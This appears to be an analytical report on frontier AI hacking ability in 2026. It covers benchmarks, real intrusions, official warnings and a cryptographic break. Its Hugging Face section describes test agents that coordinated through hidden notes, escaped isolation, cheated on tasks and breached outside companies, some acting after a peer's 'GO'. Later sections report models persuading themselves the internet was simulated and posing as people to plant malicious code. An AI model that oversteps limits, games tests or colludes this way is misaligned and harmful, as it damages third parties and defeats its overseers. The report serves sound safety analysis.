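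Memory of the older flaws may explain some of that fall, but probably not all of it. *ExploitBench* uses flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected would allow a complete exploit. OpenAI's announcement gives no such assurance about the 20 newer ones, so a perfect score on them may have been impossible. During the test the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have remembered. The 39% is the more useful figure for judging what the model can do with a newly published flaw. It also suggests that readers should generally be wary of near-perfect scores on old flaws.

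Anthropic handled contamination similarly in a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that thieves had attacked after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview successfully attacked all 12 in simulation and would have stolen about $35 million, some $15 million more than the next best model. The sample is small, and a couple of contracts holding large sums account for much of the difference, but the models could not have memorized these attacks from their training data.

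OpenAI's most striking evidence comes from tests led by human experts. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its Critical rating on these results and the others. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how much the experts helped, which matters because the rating is about what a model can do without a person guiding each step.

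Irregular's independent results are more mixed. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of what a model will find difficult are imperfect. The successes were still serious. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser, and a less dramatic one in an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off one of the main defences in the browser test, so that flaw alone would not have given an attacker control of the whole browser.

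Irregular concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while OpenAI says its experts saw the model defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both statements can be true, because hardening is a matter of degree, and the two organisations chose different targets and may have allowed different amounts of time. The fairest reading is probably that GPT-6 Astra can beat some strongly defended software some of the time, but that nobody has shown it can do so reliably across many products.

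### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Many people doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview in the spring, partly because calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it. Some critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had gone on sale without a catastrophe.

In June, Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen sets of tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both intervals are entirely above zero, so both models were very probably ahead of the trend. But the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

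The index also explains why the two models had seemed equal. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. On many older tests, both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely affect their scores. The gap became visible on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

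The sceptics had a better argument about finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, part of what looked new in April was already available to anybody. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, where nearly all the code is harmless and a model that raises too many false alarms is of little use.

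The curl project provided a test that Anthropic did not control. Mythos Preview's report on curl contained one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it found problems any better than earlier tools had. But curl's code is heavily audited and several AI tools had already searched it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on an ordinary company's code. It does suggest that earlier AI tools were good at finding flaws, as AISLE argued.

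Epoch AI largely accepts this point. It says Mythos Preview is clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that the gain in finding vulnerabilities is uncertain. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the rise coincided with Anthropic's offer of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI is more certain that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Carlini and colleagues provide some support for this. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

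One of Anthropic's internal tests helps to separate ability from spending because it gave each model the same number of attempts, one at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. At the two lowest levels of severity, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the highest level, complete control of a fully patched program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. A crash is only a sign of a possible flaw, and Mythos Preview may have used more computing power per run. Still, the results fit Epoch AI's view well, because Mythos Preview found roughly twice as many possible flaws and could do serious damage with some of them, which Opus 4.6 could almost never do.

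*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The absence of such a rise is weak evidence either way. It counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it does not show that the models were harmless, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI had put safeguards on GPT-5.5.

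By December, the original dispute over what Mythos Preview could do in April matters less, because GPT-6 Astra did better on *ExploitBench* five months later. Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The institute, which tests these models and gains nothing from their sale, has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

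### Tests without defenders or safeguards

A company that notices an intruder can disconnect machines, change passwords and bring in specialists. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody to do any of this. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over the network, and a competent team on duty might have left it much less time.

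The most relevant evidence on detection comes from another of Irregular's suites, which contains 22 smaller tasks and scores evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On the suite's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. Evasion, the skill an attacker most needs against a watchful defender, therefore seems to have barely improved between these two models, even though their results on whole networks were very different. A handful of tasks is limited evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model which takes over an unwatched network every time would do nearly as well against a bank's security team. Many smaller organisations have no such team, so Zero Energy may be fairly realistic for them in this respect.

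According to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations, the AI Security Institute switches off the detectors that look for misuse so that it can measure a model's underlying ability. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who has stolen the model or found a way past its safeguards, and almost as directly to customers whom the developer has approved for fuller access. They apply less to ordinary customers. When OpenAI used a set of known tricks to try to get forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left OpenAI's other checks to catch the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve. The institute ran the Zero Energy test only with safeguards off, so the results cannot show how far an attacker would get with them on.

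The tests can also make models look weaker than they are. The institute considers the Zero Energy result a lower bound, and says even GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or better instructions. A criminal group that expects to steal millions could easily spend more than $168 on each attempt.

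## What harm to outsiders has been recorded?

Attackers have used AI models to break into real organisations since at least 2025, and models under test have broken into several more without any attacker directing them. But the damage that can be firmly traced to a model is still modest. It remains unclear how much AI contributed to by far the largest loss, a $6.3 billion theft.

### Attacks that people directed

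According to Woodward and Rogoyski, until 2025 the documented criminal uses of language models were mostly assistance, such as improving scam emails, translating and writing malware faster. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that had used its coding agent, the first publicly reported one in which a model did most of the attacking. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

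The roughly thirty targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The model surveyed networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its own activity. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with human operators stepping in at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

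The 80 to 90% is a share of the labour, which may be quite different from a share of the damage. If an intrusion depended on two or three human decisions, the remaining 10 to 20% could have mattered most. The group's tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and independent analysts thought the new elements were how the group coordinated them and the volume of work. The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check them by hand. The maintainers of curl had much the same trouble with false reports. It has probably eased since, because later models raise fewer false alarms.

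Counts of victims are harder to find than individual cases. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report on misuse of its models. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research at Germany's Fraunhofer society, indexes the report under 37 of Anthropic's codes for threat actors. The 2025 campaign has one such code. The list suggests that the 2025 campaign was far from the only one, but it doesn't give the number of victims, and its length may partly reflect a more thorough search by Anthropic.

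In the same month, Google published a case in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours, according to Lee Kwang-wook (2026) in *AI & Law*, a lawyer's column for the Korean news site iNews24. The case is better evidence of how fast such attacks can be than of how often they happen. If they were common, one would expect a visible rise in attacks, and by Martin's account nobody had yet seen one.

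### The Binance theft

On about 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Within days, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The harm may extend well beyond Binance, because US agencies regard stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

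Binance traced the theft to an engineer's hacked laptop and a gap in its system for approving transactions. The investigation it later published, which Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, covers, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI model write software with little human checking.)

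People disagree about how much AI mattered. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, who told Yahoo Finance after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". That may be true in general, but it does not identify any step in this theft that needed AI. Zhao also has a reason to prefer an explanation that applies to every company, because the one he founded was robbed. Lee wrote four days after the theft that nobody had confirmed that the attackers used AI, but thought it likely because they had beaten one of the best-defended exchanges in the world. That inference is weak, since US authorities had already linked TraderTraitor to other large cryptocurrency thefts.

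The security executive Ori Segal took nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which was Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's account fits the public facts best. Fake interviews and hacked laptops are old methods, and months of preparation don't suggest that a machine did the work quickly. Ordinary scripts could have carried out the thousands of seemingly automated transactions the thieves used to launder the money. The thieves could still have used a model to write messages or build software on their own computers, and Binance's investigators would have had little chance of noticing.

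If Segal is right, the theft is also an awkward example of a capability externality, because some of the loss fell on a company that had chosen to use the AI tool. Lee warns more generally that an AI assistant that can search files, send email and operate a payment system gives whoever hijacks it the same permissions, and that the company's login checks won't detect anything wrong. The danger depends more on what the company lets the assistant do than on how well the assistant can hack. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, treats AI mainly as something that will make such thefts worse, which is easier to defend than the claim that AI explains this one.

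### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented intrusion by AI models happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running the exploit-writing test ExploitGym on several of its own models. No criminal was behind it. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that did most of the damage and that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running during these tests. The main remaining barrier was that the models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server that did.

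Trouble with that server had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents (separate copies of a model, each working on its own task) started leaving notes for one another on it during training. Some also found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed both that month. On 27 June a security tool flagged the notes, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 4 July the agents had overloaded the server until it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing.

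By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, using previously unknown flaws. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere and chose Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold them. Between 10 and 13 July they got into the company's live systems using other previously unknown flaws, along with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

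The attack did nothing for the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether a model had used the intended flaw. But the agents had read online that the test did check this, so they spent days breaking into another company to satisfy the requirement.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Its staff worked around the clock to remove the intruders and rebuild the affected machines. According to OpenAI's (2026) first announcement and updates, the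 agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and into accounts on four other services, two of which they used to relay traffic or store data.

OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Such tests can therefore harm the developer, which gives it some selfish reason to contain them that it doesn't have when a customer attacks a stranger. That reason was evidently not enough, because OpenAI had not applied its existing monitors to these tests. It calculates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

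When Hugging Face investigated, it first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, as they would an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards that protect outsiders from a model's users can evidently also hinder an outsider who is under attack.

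OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It promised stricter isolation, and now requires reasoning monitors when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff must stop any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve its documents.

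### Meta and other developers

On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models, Muse Spark, had also hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed the testing firm Irregular for a faulty setup that had given the model internet access. Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement brief and vague. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow.

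Other developers and testers have had similar incidents, many of which Willison has collected:

| Who ran or commissioned the test | Outsiders affected | How the models got online | Became public (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, accounts on four other services | Exploited an unknown flaw | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Faulty setup at Irregular | 30 July |
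| Meta | One unnamed company | Faulty setup at Irregular | 5 August |
| AI Security Institute | Open-source maintainers and others, in attempts that failed | The institute gave them access | Early August |
| Google | Three companies | In a test run by Irregular | 18 September |

Three of the five rows in the table involve Irregular, as does a separate incident in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. The table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that every developer independently lost control of its models, but it shows how one contractor's mistake can affect several competing developers when they rely on the same firm.

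After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for such cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. The most serious exposed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it obtained there to get further into that company's systems.

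The AI Security Institute's incident did less damage but was in some ways more unpleasant. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges, the agents took unauthorized actions online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a day trying to get the maintainers of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, partly by posing as other people. Someone spotted the malware and warned the others. The institute knows of no real harm, but volunteers had to spend time dealing with an attack caused by a test.

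Some incidents happened outside hacking tests. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated blocks and into nonpublic parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, relays a news report of a smaller case from ordinary use, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal, a small loss for someone who had no dealings with it or its developer.

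### Did the models overstep, or did their operators fail to contain them?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced any limits. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, was likewise worried about weak safeguards around a very capable system, not a malicious AI. The missed warnings in May and June support this view, as does OpenAI's finding that, in a later version of the test, models were over a hundred times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

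But the agents' written reasoning suggests that they did not simply follow instructions. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the scope of its task. Another stopped because the task did not cover real systems, then resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others saw the same messages and refused to take part. Agents with similar instructions behaved differently, so the instructions alone cannot explain what happened.

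OpenAI accepts both explanations and adds a third that connects them. In training, some agents had earned rewards after getting answers by forbidden methods, which may have taught the model to try such methods again. If so, the overstepping was partly a result of the company's choices. The first two explanations call for separate remedies: better isolation to close gaps in the network, and better training to change what a model attempts.

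Faulty isolation explains more of the Anthropic and Meta cases than of OpenAI's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that setup errors put the Anthropic and Meta models online, while OpenAI's agent found its own way out of isolation. Anthropic had also told its models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think that any company they encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

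Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases with different tasks. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 but still at "concerning rates".

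In a follow-up test, OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy security systems, so that a model could either work on the task or try to break into the decoys. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none, although Astra still solved some of the tasks as intended. Both models ran without working safeguards, so the 56% does not show how often Sol would do this for a customer.

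This is good evidence that a model's behavior matters as well as its containment, because the two models had the same opportunity to misbehave and only one took it. It is weaker evidence that Astra is safe, because OpenAI built the test around a known failure that it had been training its models to avoid, and a model may behave differently outside a simulation. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which shows how hard it is to predict from a simulation what a model would do to a real company.

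### Why the record is incomplete

Many victims don't know they were attacked. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. Victims that do know often have little to gain from saying so, since they may lose customers or face legal action. OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a public library of code, in May, but this came out only in September, when outside researchers published a report.

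Investigators also find it difficult to tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. Hugging Face could tell from the speed and number of actions in its detailed log that an AI agent was at work. But when it published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model it was, or whether the attacker had rented or downloaded it. It found out only because OpenAI came forward. A criminal who uses a model only to write an exploit leaves the victim much less evidence of AI use, and if the model is open-weight, no developer has a record of the conversation. The known cases therefore probably over-represent attacks that a hosted model carried out itself.

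For much of the rest, the public depends on companies to report on themselves. Google learned of its three break-ins in July but disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said they had not warranted disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. In its first announcement, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". Fortune (2026) reported that over the following days OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed in its full report that in May staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

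A company might also exaggerate to promote its model, as sceptics suspected with Mythos Preview. The Hugging Face case is more trustworthy than most because the victim published its own account before OpenAI did. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of events, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate study of the models' behaviour.

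Even a perfect record of attacks would not show how much harm AI had added, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the espionage group of 2025 used a model to break into three of its thirty targets. If the group could have attacked only ten targets by hand and broken into one, the model added two intrusions. If its human hackers would have broken into the same three targets anyway, the model added none, even though it did nearly all the work in the actual attacks.

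The Hugging Face break-in would not have happened without AI models, because no human would have broken into the company to cheat on OpenAI's test. All of the harm is therefore due to the models and the people who ran them. Binance lost far more, but TraderTraitor was already robbing cryptocurrency platforms. Without the exchange's AI tool, the group would have needed another way in, and nobody outside it knows whether it had one.

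## When does hacking ability become a national security matter?

Police forces and companies' own security staff deal with most cybercrime, whether or not the criminals use AI. Hacking becomes a national security concern when it threatens something a whole country relies on and is too much for police and security staff to handle. Governments have not turned this into a public rule. The United States has a secret threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained that they could not tell how the administration judges a model's risk to national security.

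The four questions below combine the concerns that officials and their critics raised in 2026. No government has adopted them as a test.

- Does the ability expose classified networks, infrastructure, the financial system or something else that a whole country relies on?
- Does it reach hostile states, or groups that could not attack such systems before?
- Does it work on hardened targets without expert help?
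- Could the harm spread faster than anyone can repair it?

Whether an attack is a national security matter depends more on what the attacker can reach than on how much money the victim loses. After thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, people could still collect their wages and buy food. An attack that caused a much smaller financial loss but stopped payments or electricity for a week would hurt millions of people who have no way to protect themselves. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, argued in Fortune (2026) for directing investment to the weakest parts of a country's infrastructure, in sectors that can't afford to secure themselves. But reach isn't enough to define a national security matter, because power companies, banks and armies run much of the same software as everyone else, and the term would mean very little if it covered every flaw in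 a component like curl.

Who gains the ability also matters. The strongest states already employ excellent hackers, so a model mostly lets them attack more targets at once. A small criminal gang could gain skills it never had, and governments find it harder to deter a gang they can't locate than a state with an economy to lose. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos came close to some of the very best human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Such an ability soon spreads. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own, joined the FBI in warning that Chinese firms were copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their answers (NSA, 2026). In December the AI Security Institute found that an open-weight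 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5. Even a plain theft can become a security matter if the thief spends the money on weapons, as US agencies believe North Korea does.

Whether a model can break into hardened targets matters because the systems a country most depends on should be the best defended. A model that can beat only neglected machines adds to crime, but installing updates and switching off unused services still works against it. Whether the model needs expert help matters because experts are scarce. A model that needs an expert mainly strengthens organisations that already employ hackers. If it doesn't need one, almost anyone who can get the model and pay for it becomes a possible attacker.

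A country can tolerate many software flaws if it fixes them promptly. But organisations often take weeks to fix even the flaws that attackers already use, and power stations may take far longer because their owners are reluctant to shut them down for an update. A bank can restore its records from a backup, but some harm can't be repaired, such as a spy learning a secret.

### Did Mythos break into classified American systems?

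On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. According to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Warner named as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Taken literally, the statement would mean that a model had broken into some of the best-protected networks in the world.

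The hearing offers little support for Warner's story. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research institutes. None came from the NSA, so nobody from the agency was there to confirm or correct what he had said. Warner was arguing at the time for mandatory testing of new models before release, and the story helped his case.

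Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the incident was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation simulates an attack on itself to find its weak points. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. An anonymous official told Finley that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. This is a much smaller claim than Warner's. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, later wrote that it should not be read literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". The NSA declined to comment and has not published its findings, so the public doesn't know where in the networks the testers started, how many systems they tried or how much of the work the human experts did.

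Several security specialists thought the threat was overstated. Jake Williams of the security advisory firm IANS pointed out in the firm's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. That is a good reason not to worry much about ordinary criminals, but a hostile intelligence service may get in by recruiting an insider or tampering with equipment before delivery.

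Adrian Sanabria, also of IANS, said that all the evidence since the model's release showed it needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws. But Anthropic says engineers with no security training had already used it to get a working exploit overnight. Sanabria's objection is also weaker now, because by November two OpenAI models had taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without human help. However, nobody was defending that network, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular rated Elite, so these models may still be unable to break into a real classified network.

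More than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter opposing the administration's restrictions on Anthropic. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This is a fair argument against singling out one company, but it also implies that several models already have the ability, so it doesn't ease the concern about who gains it.

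Skilled testers using Mythos most likely found real weaknesses in secret networks much faster than they could have without it. The government should take that seriously, especially where the networks are old or custom-built and their owners can't fix them quickly. Aaron Turner, another IANS expert, advised isolating such systems. But the exercise is poor evidence of what an attacker could do without the NSA's staff and access.

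### The warnings to banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of large American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs among the banks. Regulators class all the banks involved as systemically important, so trouble at one could endanger the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole system and were not just continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers had been in town for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About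 Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Almost all the public evidence that week came from Anthropic, and none of its examples specifically concerned a financial institution. Bessent later spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" and expected other companies to follow, according to the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. OpenAI did so within weeks with GPT-5.5.

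Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, and CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the company agreed. Regulators may therefore have better evidence than the public about the risks to finance.

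British institutions gave different impressions of their readiness. On 22 April, a group convened by the Bank and including major financial firms declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, warned that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They expected firms that had neglected basic security to become steadily more exposed. Both statements could be true, since the large banks are probably much better defended than the smaller firms the regulators were also addressing.

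Bailey (2026) made the most careful official argument in a July letter to a parliamentary committee. He was particularly worried about suppliers and software that many firms share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten banks fail in the same month is one in a hundred billion billion. If every outage comes from one shared supplier, the chance is 1%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, but in the second its customers may have no other working bank to use.

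Bailey also argued that AI could cause a crisis without any attacker. If models find flaws much faster, banks and suppliers have to install many more updates in less time or remain open to attack. A rushed update can itself break something and take down a bank's services. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights in several countries.

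Bailey acknowledged that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, that the models could be expensive to use at scale, and that their makers restricted access to the most powerful ones. But he warned that these limits might not last, and two of the three have since weakened. A complete attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest network typically cost $168 by November, and anyone can now download a model about as capable as Mythos 5. It remains in doubt whether models can reliably attack well-defended targets. In August Bailey told the G20 group of large economies that the risks "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test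 of how financial firms cope with disruption.

### The Five Eyes statement

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. On 22 June their cyber security agencies warned business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked companies to patch faster, cut unnecessary connections, deal with unsupported systems, control access more tightly and rehearse their response to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

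The agencies gave no test results, incidents or figures, so readers cannot check the forecast. They see classified intelligence that might support it, but they have also been urging boards to spend more on security for years and would probably have given similar advice on weaker evidence. Their prediction about the models has held up well, because GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could take over a simulated network that earlier models had failed to beat. Their warning about attacks is harder to judge, because no clear rise in attacks had appeared by September.

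### HAWK, a weakness in the mathematics

Besides the programming mistakes described so far, Mythos Preview has found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate to become a US standard. Digital signatures prove that a message or a software update really comes from its stated sender. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the signatures in use now.

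The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher found a better attack on it, in about 60 hours and for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly helped manage the project. A cost of about $100,000 is trivial for a state, and a successful criminal gang could afford it too.

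The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended.

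The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the scheme is not completely broken, but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. He adds that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. A person also reached similar results later that week, but may well have known by then that an attack existed. This context makes the model's achievement look less mysterious, but it makes little difference to anyone relying on a signature scheme whether a person or a model completes the attack.

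Finding the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK was a clear benefit because nothing had to be replaced, and the competition exists to eliminate weak candidates. If HAWK had become the standard and someone had found the attack ten years later, companies would have had to change the keys and software in a vast number of devices, some of them very hard to update. Criminals or spies might have been able to forge software updates if someone had improved the attack further before the companies finished.

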